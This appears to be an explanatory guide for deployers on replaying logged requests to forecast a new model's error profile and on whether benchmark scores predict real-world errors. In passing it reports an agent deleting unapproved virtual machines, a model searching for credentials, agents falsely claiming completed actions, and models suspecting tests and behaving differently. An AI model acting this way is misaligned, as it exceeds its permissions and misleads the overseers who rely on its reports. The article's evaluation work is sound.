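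Changes in requests, often called drift, still matter. For the typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation probably came from changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions during the same weeks. Williams and colleagues sampled requests from long periods and later concluded that the most recent ones might have worked better. An insurer's claims also vary by season, so before switching models in December, the insurer might combine November's claims with some from the previous winter, weighting each type of claim by the share it expects.

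Past requests can't show what people will ask once they have a better model. Handlers who now write difficult denials themselves may start asking the assistant to write them, and the replay would contain no such cases.

### Tools that no longer give the same answers

A replay becomes harder when the application looks things up or takes actions. The insurer may have settled the claim since the assistant wrote the letter, or replaced the policy document the assistant consulted. If the replayed assistant can access the live systems, it could also send the customer a second letter or approve a payment.

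Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having another language model simulate the tools. They used a newer model to replay about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to a coding agent. The simulator had the tool results from the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to online services. A third model then tried to tell the real run from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

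The original tool results are less useful when the new model makes different tool calls. Suppose an insurer's old model searched for "water damage" and the new one searches for "gradual leaks". The log has no result for the second search, and a simulator of the search tool might invent a policy exclusion. It would be safer to run the search on a copy of the policy collection from the day of the claim. The insurer will have that copy only if it saves dated versions, so it makes sense to start saving them well before the first replay.

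An odd environment may also lead the model to suspect a test and behave differently. This was hardly a problem in ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of ordinary test tasks. But when OpenAI replayed coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. Several models had produced the original runs, so part of the gap may come from Astra itself rather than the replay. The comparison between Astra and its predecessor barely changed when OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model showed suspicion.

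### What carries over to a deployer

The five steps carry over well, but OpenAI's accuracy figures may not. The ChatGPT study excluded business accounts and requests that arrived through OpenAI's programming interface, which many deployers use to connect to a model. It also excluded conversations with attached files, but a claims assistant works mostly from files. The study followed successive models from one company, so it offers no direct evidence about switching suppliers.

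The 20 kinds of misbehavior also differ from most errors in an inventory. None of them corresponds to leaving out a fact the customer needed, for example. This difference may help the insurer, because reviewers can check a letter against the policy, whereas OpenAI's grader often had to infer from the model's reasoning whether it had misled someone. Task errors are also usually far more common. The most frequent kind of misbehavior in the GPT-5.4 data occurred in about 0.3% of messages, while 9% of the insurer's letters contain an error. Replaying a few hundred claims can therefore provide useful information about common failures, but not about very rare ones.

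Privacy rules may limit which requests a deployer can replay. OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, removed identifying details automatically and published only overall rates. An insurer's files contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details, and permission to handle a claim may not cover sending the file to a new supplier for a test. The insurer should resolve this with its lawyers before copying any files.

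Removing personal details can also hide errors. If the insurer blanks out every address, reviewers can't see that a letter went to the wrong one, so it works better to replace each address with its own invented one throughout. Shifting all the dates in a file by the same number of days preserves the intervals between them but may move a loss into the period of a different policy. If some customers refuse permission, the replay covers only the others, so the insurer may have to reweight the results, as in a pilot with volunteers.

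A deployer without usable logs might use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that users of a free chatbot agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts of ChatGPT's real misbehavior rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

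Public chat data predicts surprisingly well for its age, but its accuracy depends on the kind of failure. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found prediction errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds most connected with tools and longer tasks, which WildChat hardly contains. About 3% of its conversations are a single greeting. Public chats might give a rough idea of how a general helpdesk bot will behave, but they would be little help in predicting whether an insurance assistant will omit exclusions. An insurer that hasn't launched its assistant would do better to use its own old claims.

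### How error profiles change between versions

Whether all this is worth the trouble depends on how much errors really change from one version to the next. The live ChatGPT data from Williams and colleagues show large changes within seven months, in cases per 100,000 messages:

| Kind of misbehavior | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
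| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |

Hateful content more than tripled, then halved, then doubled, while help with non-violent wrongdoing fell every time. Changes in requests account for some of this, but replay, which gives both models the same requests, also shows mixed changes. In its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that the model would make about 30% fewer false claims of completed work in ChatGPT than GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI replayed its own employees' coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Monitoring of real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had approved deleting three virtual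 machines. When the model couldn't find them, it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking.

Flags mostly fell with the next model change, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. On 54,218 replayed coding tasks, flags for severe misbehavior fell from 73 to 34, and the share of tasks with minor flags fell from 19.5% to 13.6%. But Astra received more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials. An organization that looked only at the total might have relaxed its checks just as this security problem became more common.

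These examples make it risky to assume that a better model will make the same mistakes, only less often. But they come from one company's models and mostly involve misbehavior, so they don't show how often an upgrade changes the errors in claim letters.

### Rechecking the inventory after an update

To recheck its inventory, the insurer could replay 300 recent claims through both models and have reviewers read the letters without knowing which model wrote them. It should generate new letters with the old model instead of reusing the ones it sent, so that any flaw in the replay affects both sides. The result might look like this:

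| Failure mode | Old model | New model | Both models | Only the old | Only the new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted exclusion | 12 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Wrong date or amount | 7 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong policy cited | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unapproved promise | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Other kinds | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

If each faulty letter has one error, each model wrote 27 faulty letters, an error rate of 9%. But the new model omits fewer exclusions and promises more payments that nobody approved. Claims on which both models fail don't help show which is better, so the comparison uses only the last two columns. If the models were equally prone to unapproved promises, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur about 4% of the time. Because the comparison covers five rows, one such split could still be due to chance. Since these promises are expensive, the insurer should replay another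 few hundred claims and count only unapproved promises before it decides.

Reading 600 letters takes up to 50 hours. A model grader could reduce that, but the insurer would first have to measure its accuracy on the new model's letters. The insurer should start with the permanent tests from red-teaming, because they take little time and a failure may be enough to reject the new model.

After a successful replay, the insurer can release the new model gradually. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5% to 10% of requests to a changed application, watching it for 24 to 48 hours and going back to the old version if results get worse. That advice is about changes to a model's instructions, which are also worth rechecking because they can improve one kind of result and harm another. Two days is enough to notice crashes or badly formatted letters. But 5% to 10% of the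 insurer's output over two days is only about 70 to 130 letters, with perhaps six to 12 faulty ones. Keeping the new model at 10% for a month would produce 2,000 letters to sample from.

The insurer then compares the real rates with its forecasts. To do this fairly, it has to keep the definitions, grader and replay software unchanged until the comparison is finished. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its replay software in the meantime.

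A supplier may also change a model without changing its name. The insurer can check for this by rerunning the same 100 old claims every month, with the same saved documents, and comparing the results with those from its usual random sample of new letters. If errors rise on the old claims, the model or something else in the application has probably changed. If they rise only in the new letters, the more likely causes are a change in the claims or a fault in the live systems that the saved documents bypass. With 100 claims, only a large change will stand out from ordinary variation between runs.

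## Whether benchmark scores predict error profiles across models

If the insurer replayed 300 claims through each of ten candidate models, reviewers would have 3,000 letters to check, which would take about 250 hours. Benchmark scores for many models are public and free, and they could replace some of that reading if they predict errors on realistic work well enough. The most detailed comparison of benchmark scores with such errors comes from medicine.

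### How NOHARM defines a harmful error

A primary care doctor at Stanford Health Care can send a specialist a written question about a patient, and the specialist answers after reading the patient's chart. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 of these consultations, ten from each of ten specialties. They excluded any case that even one specialist objected to. They also altered personal details to protect patients and added missing facts to some cases, but the cases keep much of the uncertainty of the originals.

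For each case, the team asked eight language models for both good and bad suggestions, then merged the duplicates. That left 4,249 possible actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9:

| Rating | What the physicians thought | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 or 9 | The doctor should do this | Leaving it out (mild, moderate or severe) |
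| 4, 5 or 6 | Uncertain | Nothing |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The doctor should not do this | Recommending it (mild, moderate or severe) |

A urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back are appropriate for a simple urinary infection, while opioids or a trip to the emergency room are not. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. The tested model writes its advice as free text, and a model grader matches the advice to the list. In the latest version, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (weighted kappas of 0.80 and 0.78).

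The insurer could build something similar by listing, for 100 old claims, what each letter must mention and must not promise. Its claims handlers should write part of the list themselves. If none of the eight models proposed a necessary action, NOHARM's list may lack it, and the benchmark would then not detect an omission that every model makes.

### Why most severe errors were omissions

An early version of the study tested 31 models. The worst model made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best did so in about 9%. Omissions accounted for half of all harmful errors but 76.6% of the severe ones. A typical severe omission was failing to recommend a critical test.

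Part of that 76.6% comes from the lists of actions. Wu and colleagues included a reference program that recommended actions at random, and omissions made up 63.9% of its severe errors. The models' percentage is therefore higher than chance would produce, but only by 12.7 points. The grader may also record an omission when a model only implied an action.

How models compare also depends on whether a deployer counts errors or faulty outputs. Across the 100 cases, the two worst models made about 40 severe errors each, while a program that did nothing but reassure the patient made 29. But the program made severe errors in more cases (about 29) than any model did, because the models' errors clustered in fewer cases. A deployer should decide which to count before it compares models.

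### NOHARM against general benchmarks

The early version measured safety, completeness and restraint. Safety was a severity-weighted score for avoiding harm. Completeness was the share of cases in which a model recommended every action whose omission would do at least moderate harm. Restraint was how well a model avoided actions of doubtful value. The researchers compared these scores with five outside benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), LMArena (people's votes between chatbot answers) and MedQA (medical exam questions).

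Only three of the 15 correlations were statistically significant. Safety correlated at 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond and 0.64 with LMArena, and Restraint correlated at 0.51 with MedQA. Squaring a correlation gives R², the share of the variation in one measure that is explained by a straight-line relationship with the other. GPQA-Diamond explains 37% of the variation in Safety, and LMArena explains 41%.

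No outside benchmark significantly predicted Completeness. This is the most important of the 15 results for an error inventory, because omissions caused most of the severe harm. But a comparison of at most 31 models can easily miss a weak correlation, so the benchmarks may still weakly predict omissions.

The version of June 2026 keeps the 100 cases, the physicians' ratings and the finding that omissions dominate. It replaces the three measures with one main score, which combines how many appropriate actions a model recommends with how many of its recommendations are appropriate. A severe error reduces the score for that case to zero. The study also reports the share of cases with a severe error. These are the median R² values between each result and the general benchmarks:

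| NOHARM result | All models | Top half of models on each benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Main score | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Severe-error rate | 0.53 | 0.09 |

An R² of 0.53 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.73, which is negative because models with higher scores make fewer severe errors. Across all the models, general benchmarks predicted harm better than the early version suggested. The early figures were also the largest for Safety, whereas 0.53 is a median. The two versions used different measures and sets of models, which may explain some of the increase. However, the relationship almost disappears among the better models, which most deployers choose from.

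### What a narrow range does to a correlation

A correlation shrinks when the models have similar scores, even if the benchmark works as well as before. Suppose the insurer tested eight invented models on its claim letters:

| Model | Benchmark score | Faulty letters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25% |
| B | 30 | 15% |
| C | 40 | 13% |
| D | 50 | 19% |
| E | 60 | 17% |
| F | 70 | 7% |
| G | 80 | 5% |
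| H | 90 | 11% |

Across all eight models, the rate of faulty letters is on average two percentage points lower for every ten additional points on the benchmark. The same trend holds among the top four alone, and in both groups each model's actual rate lies four percentage points above or below it. But R² is 0.57 for all eight models and only 0.24 for the top four, because the top four's scores are closer together and so account for less of the variation in their rates.

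Statisticians call this range restriction. If the trend and the scatter stay the same, the new value is

R²(top) = R² × v / (1 − R² + R² × v)

where v is the variance of the benchmark scores in the top group divided by their variance in the whole field. For scores that follow a bell curve, v is about 0.36 in the top half. An R² of 0.53 would then fall to 0.29, and 0.62 would fall to 0.37.

Wu and colleagues found 0.09 and 0.20, so this simple calculation explains much of the drop but not all. Scores that bunch near a benchmark's maximum could explain more. For the correlation to fall to 0.09, the standard deviation in the top half would have to be about 30% of that in the whole field, compared with 60% under a bell curve. Small samples may also contribute, because a top half contains only about 14 to 20 models. With 16 models, a correlation of −0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about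 −0.69 to 0.23.

General benchmarks may therefore still contain information about the best models. But range restriction doesn't make them more useful to a deployer choosing between two of those models. In the invented table, model H has the highest score but more than twice model G's error rate.

Noise in NOHARM is a less likely explanation for the weak relationship, because models' results on its public and private cases correlate at 0.95. By the same formula, that correlation would still be about 0.88 in the top half. Results on one set of cases predict results on similar cases, graded the same way, far better than results on a general exam do. This favors a small test on the insurer's own claims over a large public test of something else.

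### Mistakes that models share

Even if benchmark scores don't show which errors a model makes, another model's errors might help predict them. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time. They also showed that this overlap grows with accuracy. Two models from different companies would agree on about 74% of their joint errors if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and on 52% if both were one standard deviation less accurate. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points.

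A second leaderboard had 349 models and up to ten possible answers per question. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance. On this leaderboard, a shared architecture or developer mattered more for agreement than accuracy did. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain some of the agreement among accurate models, since these models would tend to choose the right answer even when the key marks it wrong.

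*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found similar overlap among newer models. The study gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and 737 questions that required a written answer. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with the 60%, which comes from pairs of models. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random among three wrong options would average 67% on the same measure.

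The same study shows a limit on using one model's inventory to predict another's. All 15 models answered 95 of the 305 questions correctly, and all 15 failed only five. On the other 205, some models were right and others wrong. So other models' mistakes are a good guide to which mistake a model will make if it fails a question, but a poorer guide to whether it will fail.

Some failure modes recur across many models, though. Of the ten hardest written questions, seven asked for an exact fact, such as which judge wrote a ruling or which article of a recent law applied. The models had no access to documents or the web, so a law firm's application with a good search step might avoid many of these errors. The firm would still have good reason to check every citation, whichever model it used.

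In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that talk to patients, the most common safety failure was recognizing that a person was suicidal but not giving the number of a crisis line. Other agents invented details about doctors or pharmacies, or claimed to have taken actions they had not taken. The best agents passed 97% to 99% of conversations on clinical safety, but several of these failures still occurred among them.

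The old model's error inventory is therefore a sensible first list for the new one, but the insurer can't assume that the list is complete or that each error will be as frequent as before. Multiple-choice questions are a poor guide here, because a model that has to pick one of four answers can't leave out an exclusion or promise a payment.

### Similar scores with different errors

Two models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how often they guess instead of declining to answer when they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured this rate. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Astra had the highest rate of the four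 but ranked second on the firm's overall index.

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, but one guesses wrong on 59% of the rest and the other on 4%. The first gives about 18 wrong answers and leaves 12 questions unanswered, while the second gives about one wrong answer and leaves 29 unanswered. A helpdesk that can pass unanswered questions to its staff would probably prefer the second model, but the accuracy score would not show the difference. These guessing rates come from questions about facts, with some models at their maximum effort setting, so a model working from a claim file may guess more or less often.

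NOHARM shows a similar trade-off between saying too little and saying too much. Of the 31 models, o3-mini had the best Restraint and the worst Completeness. It seldom recommended anything doubtful, but it gave all the important advice in only 28% of cases. Across 176 single models and combinations of models, the two measures correlated at −0.69. A deployer worried about omissions should therefore be wary of a model that others praise for being concise.

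In the Colombian study, the models differed more in citation quality than in accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy ranged from 58% to 91%, while the share of correct citations ranged from 23% to 90%. Nemotron 49B ranked 11th of 15 on multiple choice and last on citations. Most bad citations referred to a real law that didn't support the claim, and only 1.6% of all citations referred to a law that didn't exist. A firm whose software checks only whether each cited law exists would therefore miss nearly all the bad citations. GPT-5.4, which had the best citations, also graded the answers. However, legal reviewers agreed with 91% of its flags for bad citations, and it graded its own answers more harshly than most others.

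A model's rank does give some information about the type of errors it makes. In the June 2026 version of NOHARM, weaker models' severe errors were more often omissions, with the odds rising by 32% for each standard deviation drop in the main score (95% interval 6% to 64%). Some of this follows from the scoring, because omitting appropriate actions lowers the main score. The result also comes from one medical benchmark, so it doesn't show that a general score would predict the same pattern in claim letters.

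Public data on each model's types of error would help. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used a method called ErrorMap to sort 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models into 17 categories. ErrorMap can also profile a single model, but their data average only about 84 answers per model, or five per category if evenly spread. That is enough to identify common types of error across models, but not to compare two models reliably. The insurer would learn more by sorting a few hundred of its own faulty letters in the same way.

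### Predicting success on a single task

A model's overall score gives every claim the same predicted chance of failure. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, instead estimates the chance for each task. Their method, called ADeLe, has three steps:

1. A language model rates each test question on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialized knowledge it demands.
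2. The tested model's results show how its success declines as each demand rises. Its ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds about half the time.
3. A statistical model uses the ratings of a new question to predict whether the tested model will answer it correctly.

The researchers tested this on 15 models and 63 tasks. The predictions were better than those of methods that used the question's text without the scales, especially for tasks and benchmarks the predictor had not seen.

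The insurer could use the method to choose which letters to read. It could rate the month's claims, estimate which are most likely to produce errors, and sample more heavily from those. It would then need to reweight the results. The method predicts only success or failure, so reviewers would still have to find out whether a faulty letter omitted an exclusion or gave a wrong date. The method also can't predict faults in the search step from a claim's difficulty, because even an easy claim becomes impossible if the policy page is missing.

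### What rankings can establish

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they have driven progress anyway, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In its summary of Hardt's book, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts many of the usual criticisms, including that researchers tune models to the tests and that results often transfer poorly to the real world.

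The defense of benchmarks is that their rankings of models can carry over to other data. Researchers tested this for ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures long used to compare image-recognition systems. They built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web pictures that matched ImageNet in size but differed from it as much as possible in other ways, and trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that the designs ranked the same as on ImageNet, and concludes that benchmarks mainly establish rankings, not the scores themselves.

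The Colombian study supports both halves of that conclusion. Models' ranks on multiple choice and on written answers correlated at 0.94, so the cheaper multiple-choice test was a good guide to how models ranked on written answers. But the best multiple-choice model got 90.5% of those questions right and scored only 0.447 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers. That score isn't a percentage of correct answers, and human experts were more generous than the study's rubric-based grader. The experts judged 42% of the written answers they checked useful to a practicing lawyer, and the grader only 9%. Even by the experts' standard, a firm that expected 90% of written answers to be usable would be far too optimistic.

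Rates of harmful answers also vary between tests. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a panel of AI graders flagged 13.4% of one model's answers to MedQA questions as critically harmful, but 2.9% of its answers to another medical benchmark, PubMedQA. Since the model was the same, the type of question probably accounts for most of the difference. A hospital could not use either rate to predict how many harmful answers the model would give to the hospital's own questions.

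However, every design in ImageNot was trained on the new data before the comparison, which deployers seldom do. The insurer usually takes models as supplied, and some may have had more training on tasks that resemble the benchmark. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics problems, but the rankings became much more alike after every model received the same kind of training before each test. A leaderboard can therefore exaggerate the advantage of a model that is familiar with the format. If the insurer doesn't plan to train the models itself, it needs to know how they rank on claim letters without that extra training.

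### Whether a score measures what its name suggests

Critics of general benchmarks question their construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a benchmark called "legal reasoning" may mostly test memory for statutes. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare general benchmarks to a storybook museum that claims to contain everything in the world. They argue that any test set is specific and finite, so it can't represent a general ability such as understanding language. They don't deny that benchmarks are useful for narrower purposes.

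*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and makes eight recommendations to benchmark designers. These include defining what the test measures, using representative tasks, preparing for models that have seen the questions in training, and analyzing the errors. A deployer can act on the last of these by asking a supplier for the wrong answers behind a score. An insurer, for example, would learn more about likely failure modes from fifty wrong answers about insurance than from a more precise score.

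BenchRisk, a 2025 project by McGregor and colleagues, examined 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could lead a reader to a wrong conclusion about a model, along with 196 ways to reduce the risk. All 26 carried significant risk on at least one of five dimensions, such as correctness or how easily a reader can understand the result. These findings don't show how often users actually reach wrong conclusions, but a deployer can use the list to question a score before relying on it.

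A test can also give an unreliable number before anyone asks what the number means. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. They examined every step between question and score, including the wording of the prompt, the limit on answer length and the software that extracts the answer. Some faults had enormous effects:

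| Model and test | Fault | Original score | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on SecEval | The length limit was below the service's minimum, so every request failed | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3.6 on RedSage-Bench | The test stopped the model at its first line break, before it had answered | 0% | 85.9% |
| Gemma-4 on a CTI-Bench task | The score ignored unreadable answers, which left two of 1,000 | 100% | 70.9% |

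These are extreme cases. Some other choices, such as how software extracts an answer, typically changed an affected model's score by only one to three points. But when the researchers standardized the procedure, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On one benchmark, the old and new rankings correlated at −0.47, so models that had ranked high tended to rank low. Rankings carry over, as Hardt argues, only if the test treats every model fairly.

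The audit covers only one field, which the researchers chose partly because faults are easy to detect there, but a deployer's own test could easily have similar faults. Reading a few dozen answers that the software marked wrong would quickly reveal missing or cut-off responses. The insurer should also save the raw letters so it can rescore them if it finds a grading mistake.

Using more benchmarks didn't add much information about types of error either. Berriche and colleagues found that a single dimension accounted for 95% of the variation in the ten models' scores on 23 tasks, so most of the tasks separated strong models from weak ones in much the same way. An organization that compared models on all 23 would learn a lot about their general strength, but little about which model misses attacks and which raises false alarms.

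### How practitioners use scores

People who work with models seem to have reached a similar view. For *More than Marketing?* (2025), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against it. The interviewees generally treated scores as a sign of which models were better, but differed on whether that was enough to base a decision on. Academics mostly found public benchmarks suitable for measuring research progress. People working on products and policy often found benchmarks, including ones their own organizations had built for specific tasks, inadequate for important decisions.

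Interviewees said that the benchmarks they found unsatisfactory had poorly defined goals and did not reflect real use. An insurer's in-house test that scored letters for "quality" on 100 invented claims could repeat both mistakes. With only 19 interviews, the study can't show how common these views are, but it suggests that an in-house test needs the same scrutiny as a public one.

Public scores are still a reasonable way to make a shortlist. If the insurer used them to cut its ten models to three, reading the letters each model wrote for 300 claims would take 75 hours in total instead of 250. A surprisingly low score may come from a fault in the test, so before dropping a model for that reason, the insurer could run ten claims through it and read the letters in under an hour.

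## Experiments that compare test scores with performance in use

After shortlisting models by benchmark score, the insurer still doesn't know how they will behave once people depend on them. Comparisons across many models, like those with NOHARM, show whether higher-scoring models tend to make fewer errors. To learn which new errors appear outside testing, researchers have to evaluate the same model on both a test and something closer to real work.

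If the model does worse at work than on the test, there are three possible explanations. The test may have measured something other than the job, the people and software around the model may have added errors, or the scoring may have missed errors in the test answers. The insurer needs to know which one applies, because the first calls for changing the test questions, the second for changing the application, and the third for changing the grading.

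Suppose the insurer tries out a chatbot that tells customers whether their policy covers a loss. The model gets 95% on the test questions, but only 70% of the customers come away with the right answer. The insurer can trace the missing 25 points by changing one thing at a time:

| What the insurer measures | Right | Points lost | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions, with software scoring the answers | 95% | | |
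| The same answers, with a claims handler grading them | 91% | 4 | The scoring missed errors |
| Real customers' claims, with all the facts supplied | 84% | 7 | The test questions differed from the job |
| What customers believe after using the chatbot | 70% | 14 | People and software added errors |

More than half of the loss occurs when customers interact with the chatbot, so a model with a slightly higher test score would hardly help.

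### Members of the public with a chatbot

Andrew Bean and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind, published as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), nearly 1,300 people received medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to name the likely condition and decide what to do next, such as see a family doctor or go to a hospital. Some used a language model, while a control group used their usual methods, such as an online search.

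VentureBeat's *Just add humans* reports that the models identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time when researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group was 76% more likely to succeed than the people with chatbots. Its success rate was therefore below about 61% if the 76% compares probabilities, or below about 48% if it compares odds. The chatbots didn't help people choose a better next step either.

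The researchers found three problems. Users often didn't know which facts to give the models, the models gave very different answers to slightly different questions, and the models mixed good advice with bad, and users couldn't tell which was which.

The missing facts point to a difference between the test and the job, because a model that receives a complete scenario never has to identify missing information and request it. Users added errors of their own when they had difficulty choosing between good and bad advice, though the bad advice came from the model. The model was sensitive to wording before any member of the public took part, so a test that worded each question in several ways could have found this problem.

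A deployer can tell some of these losses apart by reading the transcripts. If the chatbot never mentioned the right answer, the customer could not have learned it from the chat. If the chatbot did mention it and the customer still chose the wrong one, the chatbot may have presented its advice poorly.

The models in the study, including GPT-4o, came out in 2024, so the 34.5% is a poor guide to current chatbots, which may be better at asking for missing facts. The participants were also acting out a scenario. A person with a real headache knows more about it than a written description gives, and has more reason to keep asking. Still, the comparison with a control group is worth copying, because without it a deployer can't tell whether its chatbot helps people.

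### Physicians who left out good advice

In a newer experiment, Wu and colleagues studied a stronger model used by people who know the subject. In April 2026, they had 101 US physicians write plans for NOHARM cases. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources and no AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the 606 plans against the same lists of actions they had used for the models.

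Physicians' plans were better on average when they had access to AI, but even then they scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Only 72 of the 101 physicians ever messaged the supplied assistant, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 had often suggested an appropriate action that the physician then left out of the plan. Adding all of its recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the assistant's advice alone.

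So the most visible new error came from people, who left the model's advice out of the plan. The same could happen with claim letters. A handler who wants a friendlier letter might delete the paragraph about an exclusion, and an insurer that checked the edits only for corrected mistakes would miss the deletion. When reviewers compare drafts with final letters, they should also record what handlers wrongly removed.

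Scoring probably explains some of the gap, because NOHARM's strict grader can miss actions that a plan only implies. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up. Wu and colleagues suggest that physicians may not have thought it was their job to spell these out, although the instructions asked them to. In a clinic, some physicians would have discussed them with the patient anyway.

The two studies used different models, tasks and measures as well as different participants, so comparing them can't establish that chatbots mislead the public but help experts. The physicians started with a written case, so they didn't have to work out which symptoms to mention.

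The software around a model can also change its results. Wu and colleagues also typed about a tenth of the benchmark into several clinical AI products by hand. The product scored lower in every case where they had also tested the same system through its programming interface. The two rounds of testing took place at slightly different times, so updates may explain part of the difference. A deployer should still test through the screen its staff will use.

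### Code that passes its tests

The comparison is more direct in software development, because maintainers, the people in charge of a project, routinely decide whether to accept other people's changes. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, uses automated tests to grade a model's solutions to 500 real problems from open-source projects. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined whether maintainers would accept the solutions that pass these tests.

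Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 patches by people that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the patches by people, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A rate of 34%, for example, became 50%.

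Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' approval rates were 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, or 35 points without the adjustment. The size of the adjustment is uncertain, because the 95% Wilson interval for 68% of 47 patches runs from 54% to 80%. Across that range, an unadjusted approval rate of 34% would adjust to between 43% and 63%.

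The maintainers' reasons help to separate the explanations:

| Reason for rejection | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The patch doesn't solve the problem, or has bugs | The scoring missed an error |
| The patch breaks other code | The scoring missed an error |
| The code is wordy or ignores the project's standards | The test measured something else |
| The reviewer would also reject good human work | People added noise |

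Passing a patch that leaves the bug in place is a scoring error, but passing a badly written one is not, because the automated tests were never meant to judge style. METR also tried to check whether the tests rejected valid patches, by having maintainers review 31 patches that had failed. These patches covered 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one of them.

Models with almost the same score also failed for different reasons. The maintainers reviewed 61 passing patches by GPT-5, 60 by Claude Opus 4 and 63 by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the three models had scored about the same on the tests. But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models. A company with strict coding standards could not have learned this from the benchmark.

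METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style issues. The models are now old, and most of the 95 problems are small, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average.

### Scoring acceptance directly

A benchmark can include standards that maintainers care about but automated tests can't check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Cognition did this. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, they listed blockers, which are faults that would make them reject a patch, and less important quality criteria. A patch with any blocker scores zero, and other patches receive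 credit for the criteria they meet.

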